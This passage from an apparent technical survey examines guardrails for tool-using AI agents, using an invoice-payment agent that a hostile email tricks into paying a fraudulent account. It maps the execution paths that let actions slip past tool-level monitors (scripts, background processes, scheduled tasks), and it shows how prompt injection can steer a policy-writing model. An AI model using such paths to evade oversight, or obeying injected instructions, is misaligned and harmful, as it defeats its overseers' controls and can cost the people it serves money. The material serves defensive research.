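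These results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. An AI coding agent wrote the charters with access to each benchmark's documentation and sample cases, whereas a company couldn't see its attackers' methods in advance. *MAS-Guard* also can't inspect the inner workings of an outside supplier's agent. It can check the messages the agent exchanges, but checking the agent's answer won't reverse a payment it has already made with its own tools.

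### Checks that run after the action

*AgentDoG 1.5* puts its online guardrail at the end of the pipeline, just before the final reply. A proxy records everything the agent does, then holds the draft reply while the guard model reads the whole record. If the model classifies the run as unsafe, the user doesn't get the reply.

The developers chose this point because nearly all agent frameworks let outside code intervene before a reply, though they differ on where else they allow it. Checking every call would also slow down long tasks. This delay is a bigger problem for their model than for most checks because it writes an analysis of several hundred tokens before its verdict. Based on the paper's timings, the 4-billion-parameter version takes roughly 8 to 10 seconds per verdict. A lookup in the supplier records takes far less time, and the harness only needs it for calls that move money.

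According to the paper's evaluation section, the guardrail can prevent harm only if the final reply itself causes it, for example by leaking a password or disclosing a system prompt. This is more exact than the paper's description of the design, which says the guardrail will "intercept unsafe actions". Many of the original attacks in one benchmark, CIK-Bench, do their damage before the final reply, so the developers kept only 35 of its cases. In these cases, the 4-billion-parameter model reduced unsafe replies from 33 to 15, about the same as the much faster Llama Guard 3, which left 14. In 260 attempts to steal hidden prompts and similar information, the AgentDoG model reduced leaks from 109 to 70, and Llama Guard 3 stopped none.

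The third test, ClawSafety, includes financial operations, but its scoring is misleading for anyone who wants to protect payments. A case counts as unsafe if the reply indicates that the agent has completed a harmful financial action. Unsafe replies fell from 9 to 3 out of 16, but blocking a reply doesn't reverse a payment that has already been made. In the invoice example, a blocked reply might prompt the manager to investigate and recall the payment, or it might just delay the manager finding out.

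*AgentDoG 1.5* acknowledges this limitation and recommends adding selective checks on tool calls and human approval for risky actions. Checking only tool calls also leaves a gap. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks tool calls against formally written rules, notes that no such check can stop harm carried by the text of a reply.

### The argument for three separate stages

The grid has seven rows because of how this particular agent works. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) claim more generally that with fewer than three separately certified stages, some part of an agent's safety always remains uncertified. They regard the CSIRO taxonomy by Shamsujjoha and colleagues as the closest earlier work, but object that it sorts guardrails by the object they inspect, so two linked checks may rely on facts from different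 times.

The main example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed and avoid rest periods. Semantic safety means that the plan follows the request and the rules. Operational safety means that the robot acts only in surroundings where it is certified to act, which excludes Room 15 during a medical procedure. Dynamical safety concerns how the robot moves, for instance when a resident steps into the corridor.

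Bensalem and colleagues describe a run as *e* = (*p*, *w*, *x*), where *p* is the plan, *w* the state of the world and *x* the robot's trajectory. They then define the information available to a user layer, an operational layer and a functional layer:

I_U = σ(request, policies, role)

I_O = σ(I_U, sensor data, estimated world state, certified conditions)

I_F = σ(I_O, the robot's states and control commands over time)

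The symbol σ stands for all the questions that can be answered from the listed data. Each set is strictly larger than the one before. For example, two runs can have the same request and plan, but with Room 15 open in one and closed in the other. They are identical in I_U, but only one is operationally safe, so I_U is not enough to determine operational safety. Two runs with the same plan and surroundings can also differ in whether they end in a collision. The sets are strictly larger as long as both kinds of failure have some chance of happening.

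Next come three requirements for any acceptable architecture, which the paper calls desiderata:

- **D1.** The system must certify semantic safety before execution begins, using only information available before it observes the world.
- **D2.** Operational safety depends on the observed state of the world, so no earlier calculation can replace the observation.
- **D3.** Dynamical safety depends on the trajectory, so the system must enforce it while the robot moves.

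In the collapse argument, Bensalem and colleagues then consider every way to merge two of the three stages. If one stage handles both semantic and operational safety before any observation, it has to guess the state of the world or assume the worst, which violates D2. If it waits for the observation, it violates D1. If one stage handles operational and dynamical safety, its verdict on the surroundings can change with every movement, so the controller has no fixed assumption to rely on. If one stage handles semantic and dynamical safety, it has to run at two different times, so it is really two stages. They conclude that any two-stage design either violates a desideratum or actually contains three stages. They use the three stages to derive probability bounds for the whole system.

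### Whether the desiderata assume the conclusion

D2 and D3 have solid support, because a check can't use data that don't exist yet. D1 has weaker support, and the count of three depends on it. I_O contains everything in I_U, so a single check after the observation could settle both the semantic and the operational question. Bensalem and colleagues object that the agent may already have started acting on the plan by then. But they define I_O as the information available before actuation, so such a check could still stop every action. The irreversibility of actions is a good reason to authorise a plan before acting on it, but it doesn't explain why authorisation must come before observation.

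Observing can itself do harm. The paper mentions a robot that takes its cameras into a bathroom, and an office agent might open a mailbox that its user has no right to read. These cases need a check beforehand on whether the observation is allowed, but the rest of the semantic check could wait.

Another problem with the phrase "in disguise" is that it rules out counterexamples, since any two-component system that worked would count as a three-stage system with a hidden boundary. Bensalem and colleagues reply that hidden boundaries make it impossible to test and certify each stage separately. That is a good reason to keep the stages visible, but it concerns auditing and doesn't show that a merged design is less safe.

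They also dismiss worst-case rules as too restrictive to be practical. This is plausible for a robot in a busy corridor but much less so for software. For example, a bank can refuse all transfers of £2,000 or more without any information about the current run, and the invoice agent can still do its job.

The merger of operational and dynamical safety is also less clear-cut than the proof suggests. The proof requires the assessment of the surroundings to stay fixed once movement begins, but elsewhere in the paper, the operational layer keeps checking during execution and reduces the robot's autonomy if conditions get worse.

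### Agents that replan after reading

When the finance manager asks the agent to pay this week's invoices, the plan doesn't yet contain a payee, account or amount, so a user layer could confirm little more than that she may request payments. The agent decides what to pay after reading the mailbox, when its plan depends on text that strangers wrote.

The care-home robot has the same problem. If furniture blocks its way in Room 18, the functional layer reports this upwards and the user layer produces a revised plan. The new plan uses an observation, so the user layer can't certify it if D1 is taken literally. Even the first plan isn't among the data that define I_U, although the user layer has to read it.

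D1 would fit both agents if it were modified to require that each action be authorised before it takes effect, with that authority coming only from the user and the policies. The three checks would then repeat for every action instead of running once per task. This version also gives a better reason to keep the semantic check separate, based on trust more than timing. Claude Code's classifier, for example, doesn't receive tool outputs, even though they are available when it runs, because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

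Even so, some semantic checks can't come first. Requirement E concerns only what the manager wants, but its check has to wait for the final reply. Bensalem and colleagues limit their argument to single agents, because the user layer certifies a plan against one person's authority and doesn't cover messages from other agents. To handle delegation, they suggest treating those messages as a fourth set of information, with a layer that traces each instruction back to a person.

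### The third layer of an agent that only makes software calls

Bensalem and colleagues describe the functional layer in terms of collisions, force and speed. An invoice agent has no physical trajectory. It sends a call and later receives a result, with no control loop in between that would let the harness make corrections many times a second.

The nearest equivalent is a check at the moment a call takes effect. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's calls into a transaction, as a database does. It records reversible local changes and holds back external effects, such as emails or payments, until it has validated the whole group. If validation fails, it undoes the local changes and doesn't release the external effects. Such a check can use facts that didn't exist when someone approved the individual calls, such as a newly blocked supplier or the combined total of three payments.

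This provides a third stage for the invoice agent, though it works differently from the robot's. It runs once, before the payments are sent, and cannot change them afterwards. Whether the agent needs this stage depends on the tool. If `pay` checks the supplier, the ledger and the approval in the same operation that submits the payment, the second and third stages merge without losing any information. If a person approves payments in the morning and the agent sends them in the afternoon, the team needs a separate check before sending.

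## Measuring which actions a guardrail sees

The account check on `pay` can stop a fraudulent payment only if the payment goes through `pay`. Suppose the finance team also lets the invoice agent run short Python scripts to add up spreadsheets. If the machine that runs the scripts holds the bank login and can connect to the bank, a script could send money out of the company without calling `pay`. The placement grid would still look complete. The measurement framework guardscope, by Toyoda and colleagues, tests for this kind of gap.

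### Effects without a matching tool call

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* notes that runtime checks usually attach at tool dispatch, where the harness hands a call to the code that runs it. According to *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor at the boundary of the agent's machine, a check at dispatch covers only the actions the agent declares. But a declared action such as "run the tests" starts a program, which can open files, contact other computers and start more programs.

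*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a hostile tool called `validate_patch` that checks a code change, as described, and then silently deletes a system file that holds password data. The call and its output both look normal, so a guardrail that reads only those has no basis for blocking the call. Anthropic documents a related limit in Claude Code, whose rules for reading and editing files cover the built-in file tools and the file commands it recognises, but not a script that opens files itself. To restrict such scripts, Anthropic recommends a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

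In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much tool-level checks miss. Their own control, also called ActPlane, works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs make requests to the kernel, called system calls, to open a file, start another program or send data. The team took 38 rules from real software projects, such as "run the full test suite before committing", and had a coding agent write three violations of each. One used a direct tool call, one put the forbidden step inside a script, and one hid it behind a harmless-looking command. Three tool-level guardrails detected 34% to 40% of the 114 violations and almost none of the hidden ones, while ActPlane detected 77.2% of the total. Two-thirds of the violations were indirect by design, so these figures don't show how often ordinary agents act indirectly.

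Developers can also misjudge the coverage of their own systems. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system with a tool gateway in its kernel. The paper's first version claimed that the gateway covered all 123 paths. A later version replaced that claim with a new count of 59 paths, of which 43 pass a check, ten only read data or touch nothing that needs governing, and six reach resources without a check. *Metis* (2026) argues that a gate should report which paths to an effect it covers, because different tools can produce the same effect.

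### Fifteen action paths

Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect, which they identified by working backwards from how actions take effect in real harnesses. The researchers and two AI models each proposed a list and reviewed the others' lists, then all agreed on a final version. There is no proof that the list is complete.

Each path has one of three outcomes under a given control. It is checked if it crosses an enforcement point. It is prevented if something outside the control's policy blocks it, such as a network rule that forbids outgoing connections. Otherwise, the action bypasses the control. Some outcomes are conditional on how a team connects its components.

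| Path | What happens | Which controls outside the kernel check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-process tool | A function runs inside the harness and changes only its memory | In-harness controls |
| Direct operation | The harness process itself opens a file or connection | None |
| Subprocess | The harness starts another program and waits for it | In-harness controls |
| Background process | A program keeps running after the call that started it has ended | None |
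| Direct network connection | The harness or a subprocess contacts another computer | None, but a network block prevents it |
| Local intermediary | Agent code contacts a helper on the same machine, which acts or passes the message on | None |
| HTTP tool call | The harness calls a tool server over HTTP | Gateways, in-harness controls |
| Tool call over pipes | The harness calls a tool server that it runs as a child process | Gateways that carry local traffic, in-harness controls |
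| Tool call over another local channel | The harness calls a tool server through, for example, a local socket | Gateways that carry local traffic, in-harness controls |
| Nested tool call | One tool's code calls another tool server | Gateways, conditionally |
| Delegation | The harness passes work to another agent | Gateways and in-harness controls, conditionally |
| Scheduled task | The harness hands a task to a scheduler or background service | None |
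| Output used without a tool call | The harness acts on the model's text directly, for example by writing a file | None, but a network block may prevent network effects |
| Other protocol request | The harness asks a tool server for something other than a tool call | Gateways, conditionally |
| Reverse request | A tool server sends a request back to the harness | None |

Five paths cross no enforcement point outside the kernel under any design: direct operations, background processes, local intermediaries, scheduled tasks and reverse requests. (Toyoda and colleagues describe these controls as "below the kernel", although most diagrams of a computer put the kernel at the bottom.)

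### Eight places for a control

The framework then compares eight designs, labelled T0 to T7. A gateway is a separate program that relays messages between the harness and its tool servers, while in-harness controls run inside the agent's own software. The counts below come from the derived outcomes for the 15 paths.

| Design | Checked | Prevented | Conditional | Bypassed | What the control can read |
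| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T0: no control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Nothing |
| T1: gateway for HTTP tool calls | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 | Content and headers of tool requests |
| T2: T1 plus a block on direct outgoing connections | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | As T1 |
| T3: T2 with local tool calls also routed through the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | As T1 |
| T4: the harness's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Tool name, arguments, session context |
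| T5: T4 plus an HTTP gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | As T4 and T1 together |
| T6: policy engine inside the harness process | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 | Argument values |
| T7: operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | File paths, network addresses, process history |

A control in the kernel can check all actions except calls to in-process tools, which never leave the harness's memory, and some scheduled tasks. It catches a scheduled task only if the eventual action triggers one of its hooks, which are points in the kernel where a control can attach its own check. A kernel control also can't identify the tool or session behind an operation, and it picks up activity from unrelated programs.

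Agents use some paths more often than others, so 13 of 15 paths doesn't mean 87% of an agent's actions. If the invoice agent can only call a mailbox and `pay`, both over HTTP, T1 covers everything it is supposed to do. A tool that runs scripts would give the same agent several more paths. A team should therefore start from the paths its agent can use and remove those it doesn't need.

Toyoda and colleagues also sorted existing products into the eight designs, mostly from source code and documentation. Gateways form the largest group. NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall fall under T6, so at most they would check five paths and perhaps delegation. Proxies that handle only traffic to and from the model count as T0. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats the connection to the model provider as one of exactly three places to intercept an action, along with the harness and the tool protocol,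 and leaves out the kernel. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since a proxy on that connection can read a proposed call but not the action that follows.

### Comparing decisions with kernel records

A control's own log can't reveal the actions that the control never received. guardscope therefore treats the log as a set of claims and compares it with an independent record from Tracee, a sensor that observes activity in the kernel. Each run has four steps:

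1. The framework deploys a harness, a control and the sensor.
2. It attempts one action that the control's policy must deny. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. Otherwise a control that was still starting up could look as if it had a coverage gap.
3. The harness carries out a fixed set of 15 actions. No language model takes part, so every run has the same actions.
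4. The framework matches the control's decisions with the sensor's record and classifies each action.

guardscope counts an action as checked and allowed if a decision record matches it. If the control records a denial, guardscope accepts it only if the kernel record contains no trace of the action. An action that took effect without any decision has bypassed the control. guardscope labels unclear cases "indeterminate". Without the sensor, it still produces results but labels them "self-reported and unverified".

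Tool calls are easy to match to the control's log, because each carries an identifier that the control copies into it. Actions that never reach the control have no such identifier, so guardscope recognises them by their targets, such as a particular file or address, which the test fixes in advance. In everyday operation nobody fixes the targets, so linking a system call to an agent is harder. *ExecWeave* (2026) warns that a false attribution can do more damage than an explicit "unknown", because it may blame one agent for another's action.

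### What the runs found

The 15 test actions cover only four of the 15 paths: HTTP tool calls, tool calls over pipes, direct operations and direct network connections. Seven of the actions are tool calls, and the other eight write files, start processes, contact the network or access credentials.

Toyoda and colleagues ran all eight designs with an agent harness called Pi. The in-harness designs, T4 to T6, checked all seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions. For the kernel design, the team used ActPlane, which missed all seven tool calls and one direct network message. It checked the other seven actions, allowing six and denying an attempt to start a process. ActPlane and the in-harness designs each checked seven of the 15 actions, with none in common, which a coverage figure of 47% for each would not show.

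Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although nobody ran them together. The remaining action was a network message of a type that ActPlane's hooks don't cover. In the gateway runs, a block on outgoing traffic stopped both direct network actions when it was on, so it would probably have stopped this one too.

Toyoda and colleagues conclude that the runs confirmed the derived outcomes for the actions they tested, which is too generous for the kernel design. The derived table marks tool calls as checked by T7, but ActPlane checked none of them. The team explains that the table shows what a control in the kernel could check, while a real product checks only what its hooks cover. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes 13 of 15 an upper limit, and no run has come close to it.

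The kernel result comes from one release of one product, ActPlane. ActPlane failed to load on two of the Linux kernel versions the team tried, so they kept the test machine on a version where it worked.

The gateway result was more stable. T1 gave identical counts with Pi and with OpenClaw, an independently written harness.

### Combining controls outside the kernel

Adding a second control doesn't necessarily mean more actions are checked, though the second control often reads something the first cannot. In T5, the permission system reads the tool call and its session, and the gateway reads the request as it arrives on the network. T5 still checked only the seven tool calls that T4 checked alone, and the other eight actions took effect unchecked.

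The reason is simple set arithmetic. If *C*ᵢ is the set of paths that control *i* checks, a combination of *n* controls checks:

*C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ

Combining designs covers only the paths that at least one of them checks, so the five paths that no design outside the kernel checks stay unchecked however many of those designs a team uses.

Toyoda and colleagues make the broader claim that composition adds information "but not coverage". That holds for the five paths but not for every combination. Adding T4 to T3 adds checks on in-process tools and subprocesses, and T3's network block prevents direct connections that T4 would miss. According to the derived table, the pair would check five other paths and prevent one. Four more would depend on the set-up, and the original five would remain unchecked. The table may also understate T5's coverage, because it marks nested tool calls and other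 protocol requests as bypassing T5 but as conditional for the same kind of gateway used alone.

The test actions covered only one of the five paths, direct operations. The claim about the other four is inferred from where they run and hasn't been tested. It is plausible, since a background process that outlives its tool call doesn't return to the harness for another decision.

### Why process spawning appears under two outcomes

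The derived table marks subprocesses as checked by all three in-harness designs, but in the runs, "process-spawn" actions bypassed those designs every time. The table's prediction at first appears to have failed.

The process-spawn action was probably counted as a direct operation, because subprocesses aren't among the four tested paths and direct operations are the only good fit. In that case, the harness process started a program itself, without sending a tool call through its dispatcher. When an agent requests a shell command through a tool, the request does pass through the dispatcher, and a permission system can refuse it. The paper doesn't state this, but its table and results would otherwise contradict each other.

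The test never included a subprocess that the agent requested through the dispatcher, so we can't tell from the measured bypass whether permission prompts catch ordinary shell commands.

The boundaries of "direct operation" are also unclear. The paper's examples include Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files, and Anthropic documents permission rules for those same tools. A team should check whether its own harness sends file operations through the permission system, rather than infer this from the label.

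Even for subprocesses, "checked" is a weak result. The in-harness control inspects the request that starts the program, and guardscope counts the program's later operations as part of that checked call. Tool-level guardrails detected almost none of Zheng and colleagues' hidden violations, which fit this pattern. Toyoda and colleagues acknowledge that a checked action has only crossed an enforcement point. The control may still make the wrong decision or apply a badly written policy.

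### Coverage against meaning

Suppose a kernel control monitors the machine that runs `pay`. When the agent pays a supplier, the control sees a process open a connection to the bank. The connection is encrypted, so the control can't distinguish the genuine payment from the fraudulent £1,840 one. The guardrail on `pay` covers far fewer actions, but it can read the account number.

Claude Code's sandbox, which people already use, has the same trade-off. Anthropic says the sandbox's restrictions apply to every script and program that a command starts. The built-in network proxy enforces a list of permitted hostnames but doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. It can therefore stop a connection to an unlisted site, but not a harmful upload to a permitted one.

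ActPlane's results on a wider range of tasks show the drawbacks of this approach. Without a guardrail, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of a benchmark's 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. According to Zheng and colleagues, the other 28 involved harmful messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside another service, such as a database. A payment is also a change inside another service. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it, because its rules matched harmless operations that resembled forbidden ones.

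A refusal from the kernel also gives the agent little information, normally just a permission error. With ActPlane's explanations, the agent complied after 97.7% of detected violations. When Zheng and colleagues removed the explanations, it complied after 31.4%. The explanations came from reasons written into the rules, since the kernel has no information about a command's purpose. A separate AI agent wrote the rules for this test.

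Joos and Pradel try to get both coverage and meaning by giving a system-call check the task, the tool call and the agent's reason for making it. A language model judges whether each unfamiliar system call is necessary and safe before the kernel carries it out. In 340 attacks on coding agents, this reduced the attacks' success rate from 99.41% to 10.59% and added an average of 47 seconds to each harmless task. The added context helps the check catch a tool that deletes an unrelated file, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong account number inside an encrypted payment.

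Timing matters as much here as at the tool call. ActPlane can block some operations before they happen, but it stops others by killing the process afterwards. In the guardscope runs, it loaded in a mode that, by Zheng and colleagues' description, supports observation and killing the process afterwards. Killing the process may limit the damage from a program that makes many harmful changes, but it comes too late to stop a payment that needs only one message to the bank.

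*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes dividing the work between a task-aware check and the kernel. The check lists the permitted operations, and the kernel restricts the tool and every program it starts to that list. For the invoice agent, a simple version would let only the payment service connect to the bank and store the bank login only there. The kernel or network rule would then force payments through `pay`, where the account check runs.

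### Proof that a guardrail ran

A customer of an outside payment agent can't inspect its harness or attach a sensor to its machine, so they have to trust the developer's statement that a guardrail is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of that trust with a cryptographic proof.

The developer runs the agent and an open-source guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that hardware protects from the rest of the machine. When the program containing the guardrail loads, the environment records a hash of it, *m*. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. For a user's input *x* and the agent's response *r*, the program also computes:

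*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

The environment signs *m* and *d*. The customer checks the signature, compares *m* with the hash of the published guardrail program, and recalculates *d* from the conversation. If all three checks succeed, the published program produced that response to that input. The developer can keep its own agent secret.

Jin and colleagues tried changing the guardrail's code, the signed document and the response, and the customer's check caught all 210 attempts. The protected environment increased response times by an average of 34%, and it needed a server that cost about 18 times as much as a small ordinary one.

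A guardrail can judge wrongly even when the proof is valid. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails Jin and colleagues used, identified only 54% of unsafe items in their test. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and search for harmful responses that it accepts. Relying on the proof also means trusting the cloud provider and assuming that the guardrail program has no flaw that lets the undisclosed agent bypass it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising a valid proof as proof of safety.

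The proof also doesn't cover many of the actions that guardscope looks for. The value *d* covers the request and the reply, but not the payments in between. The customer has to read the published program to find out whether the guardrail also checks tool calls. Even then, the proof covers only what passes through that program.

Signed logs have a similar limit. *CATP* (2026) describes signed receipts that tie an authorisation decision to one specific action, but a receipt offers no evidence about later entries or logs that the operator hasn't disclosed. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness. Signatures can show that the entries haven't been altered, but not that every event was recorded. To support a claim such as "every external action is logged", an auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write and that no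 relevant action can bypass.

The invoice agent's company already has such a record in its bank statement. Suppose the company claims that every payment the agent made in March passed the account check. An auditor can compare the agent's payments on the statement with the guardrail's log. By Zhao's rules, one payment without a matching check contradicts the claim, as long as the log is complete for March. If part of the log is missing and no other payment contradicts the claim, the claim is undecidable. The bank must also be able to distinguish the agent's payments from those that staff make, which is easiest if the agent has its own login.

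## Rules that guarantee one property

The account check on `pay` is a symbolic guardrail, so under certain conditions it can make a bad payment impossible. An auditor with a bank statement can find one only after it has gone out. The check applies an explicit rule, so the same call and the same supplier records always give the same verdict. A neural guardrail might instead use a language model to judge whether a payment looks suspicious. Its developers can measure how often it errs, but they can't rule out an error on the next payment.

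Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, set out the conditions for their own system, FORGE. Before an agent acts, FORGE gathers facts about the action and the events that may have influenced it. It then applies rules in Datalog, a logic language whose evaluation always ends with a single answer. A rule for the invoice agent might be:

Deny(*a*) :- Payment(*a*), not AccountOnFile(*a*)

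FORGE denies a payment if its account is not the one on file. A denied action never runs if two conditions hold. The first is complete mediation, which means that every relevant action reaches the check before it takes effect. A script with its own bank login would break this condition. The second is faithful observation, which means that the facts the check uses are accurate. A falsified supplier record would break it.

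The guarantee also covers only the rule as written. For example, a rule that compared payees' names would still let the fraudulent £1,840 payment through. A rule can use only the data the check receives.

### How many requirements rules can enforce

For *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University examined how much of what people want from an agent fits into rules like this. They began with 80 benchmarks that test the security or safety of tool-using agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety policy at all, and 19 set only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Seven stated requirements precisely enough for someone to verify them from the agent's actions. (The other five were unclear.)

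Unstated requirements can contradict each other. One task in a customer-management benchmark requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified. Another requires it to answer almost the same question, so no rule could satisfy both.

Two of the seven benchmarks with verifiable requirements apply them only to single tasks. The other five cover agents with a narrow job, whose tasks and tools are limited enough that people can list the requirements in advance. The invoice agent is this kind of agent.

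The team then broke three policies into individual requirements. Two were existing policies from τ²-Bench, which covers customer service, and CAR-bench, which covers an in-car voice assistant. The third was for MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records. It had no safety policy, so the team had language models write one. Rules could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%). They could enforce 59 of 69 (86%) in the two existing policies but 34 of 57 (60%) in the model-written one, so the overall figure depends a lot on which policies are included.

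The team considered six kinds of rule, shown here with examples for the invoice agent.

| Kind of rule | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API validation | Compares a call's arguments with known facts | Refuse `pay` unless the account matches the supplier's record |
| Schema constraint | Rejects output of the wrong form | Refuse a payment whose amount isn't a number |
| Temporal logic | Restricts the order of calls | Refuse `pay` until the purchase-order lookup has finished |
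| Information flow | Keeps certain data out of certain places | Keep emailed account numbers out of `pay` |
| User confirmation | Has code, not the model, ask the user | Show the manager the exact payment and wait |
| Response template | Replaces the model's wording with fixed text | List held invoices in a standard format |

API validation alone handled 81% of the enforceable requirements in τ²-Bench, 65% in CAR-bench and 47% in MedAgentBench. Only five of the 93 requirements needed temporal logic or information flow, the two kinds of check that take the most work to build.

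The other 33 requirements concerned tone, invented information, conversational procedure or common sense. One bars an airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which leaves "explicitly" open to interpretation. The team notes that a rule could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That rule would be precise, but it would also block compensation for a customer who asks for some money back.

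### Effects on violations and task success

The team ran agents on all three benchmarks with and without the rules. The agent's prompt contained the full policy either way.

| Benchmark and agent model | Runs that broke an enforceable requirement, without rules | Task success without rules | Task success with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
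| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | – | – |

With the rules on, violations fell to 0% everywhere, but this is weak evidence because the same rules were used to block violations and to count them. CAR-bench's own policy score, which relies partly on a language model's judgement, is better evidence, and it rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

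Task success rose in every comparison, though the gains on τ²-Bench were too small to be statistically significant. The team suggests that a blocked agent learns why its call failed and tries something safer, when it would otherwise have finished with the wrong result.

Some rules needed extra tool arguments. The airline's `cancel_ticket` tool now takes a user ID, which the rule compares with the ticket owner's. But the agent fills in that ID, so a customer who persuades it to enter the owner's ID can cancel someone else's ticket. The harness should take the ID from the login session instead.

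Adding an invoice number to `pay` creates the same weakness. The agent could attach the number of a real unpaid invoice to a fraudulent payment, so the harness must also compare the payee and amount with that invoice.

### Tracking where a value came from

Information-flow control labels data when it enters the agent and checks the labels at the proposed tool call. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system of this type, FIDES. One label records whether data is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and another records who may read it. Anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted:

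T ⊔ U = U

Applied naively, this would paralyse the invoice agent. Once it had read a stranger's email, its whole conversation would be untrusted, and a rule against consequential actions in untrusted contexts would block every payment. FIDES gets around this by hiding the email from the model that plans:

1. The manager's request enters as trusted.
2. The mailbox tool returns the emails. FIDES stores their text in variables and gives the planning model only the variables' names.
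3. A separate model with no tools reads the text and extracts the payee, account and amount into new variables, which remain untrusted.
4. The planning model proposes `pay` with these variables as arguments.
5. FIDES fills in the values and checks their labels. If the policy demands a trusted account number, it refuses the call.

This stops both versions of the fraud, with and without a hidden instruction, because the label depends on the account number's source, not the email's content. It also blocks genuine invoices until the agent takes the account number from the supplier records. But a tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments, so if the agent looks up a record using a supplier name from an email, the record is untrusted too. Policies in FIDES can make exceptions for values that an attacker can manipulate only in limited ways, such as a choice from a fixed list of suppliers.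 An attacker might then influence which supplier gets paid, but couldn't introduce a new account.

Costa and colleagues show that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning that confidential data does not flow directly to places where outsiders can read it. Outsiders may still infer something from the agent's choices. If it stops making payments, for example, they may guess that the company is short of cash. The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the user's messages, the system prompt and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

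On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected GPT-4o agent. None succeeded against FIDES, by the team's manual count. But FIDES completed far fewer banking tasks even without any attack, 52.5% compared with 98.8% for the unprotected agent. Many of those tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. A better model can't complete these tasks under this policy, but it does help on others. On travel tasks, FIDES's success rate rose from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with o1, an early reasoning model.

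CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the plan even earlier. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model turns the user's request into a short program, and an interpreter runs the program while tracking the source and permitted readers of every value. A hostile email can't add a step to the program, but it can still put a false value, such as a wrong account number, into an existing step. The policy at the tool call has to catch that value.

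### Permissions that can't grow without approval

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put their guardrail entirely at the proposed tool call. Its rules allow or forbid calls by tool name and arguments, and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, then compares the calls that the old policy *P* and the new policy *P*′ allow:

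*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Progent applies a new policy automatically if it allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval. This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, even if a hostile email has manipulated the model that writes the policy.

However, the guarantee doesn't protect the invoice payment. Suppose the manager's request leads to a rule that allows `pay` for any account and any amount under £2,000. After the agent has read the emails, the model proposes to restrict `pay` to the account numbers in them, including the attacker's. Progent applies the new policy because it allows fewer calls than the old one, and the fraudulent payment passes. Shi and colleagues' example has the same structure, with the agent looking up the user's Slack name and the policy then allowing messages only to that name. If the initial policy didn't allow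 payments, the change would need approval, but the approver would still have to spot the wrong account number.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues measured both results with every expansion approved automatically, so the figures reflect how well the model writes rules and provide little evidence about the guarantee. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone, which the model writes before any outside text arrives, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When people reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. This review may be less work than it seems, since only 6% of updates were expansions.

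Attackers who know the defence might do better. Toyoda and colleagues found only one published test in which attackers adapted to a monitor of this kind. That test used a single attack template against Progent, and Progent remained effective.

### Triggers and conditions

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Rules can run before an action, when the agent's surroundings change, or when the agent finishes. A rule that runs when the agent finishes would suit the requirement that the invoice agent report every invoice it held back.

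AgentSpec guarantees that a rule's response follows whenever its trigger occurs and its condition holds. Whether the rule works as intended still depends on the condition and the response. If the family check compares only first names, a new colleague named Bob could receive the money. One available response is to have a language model re-examine the agent's plan, and a rule that uses it guarantees the re-examination but not a correct verdict.

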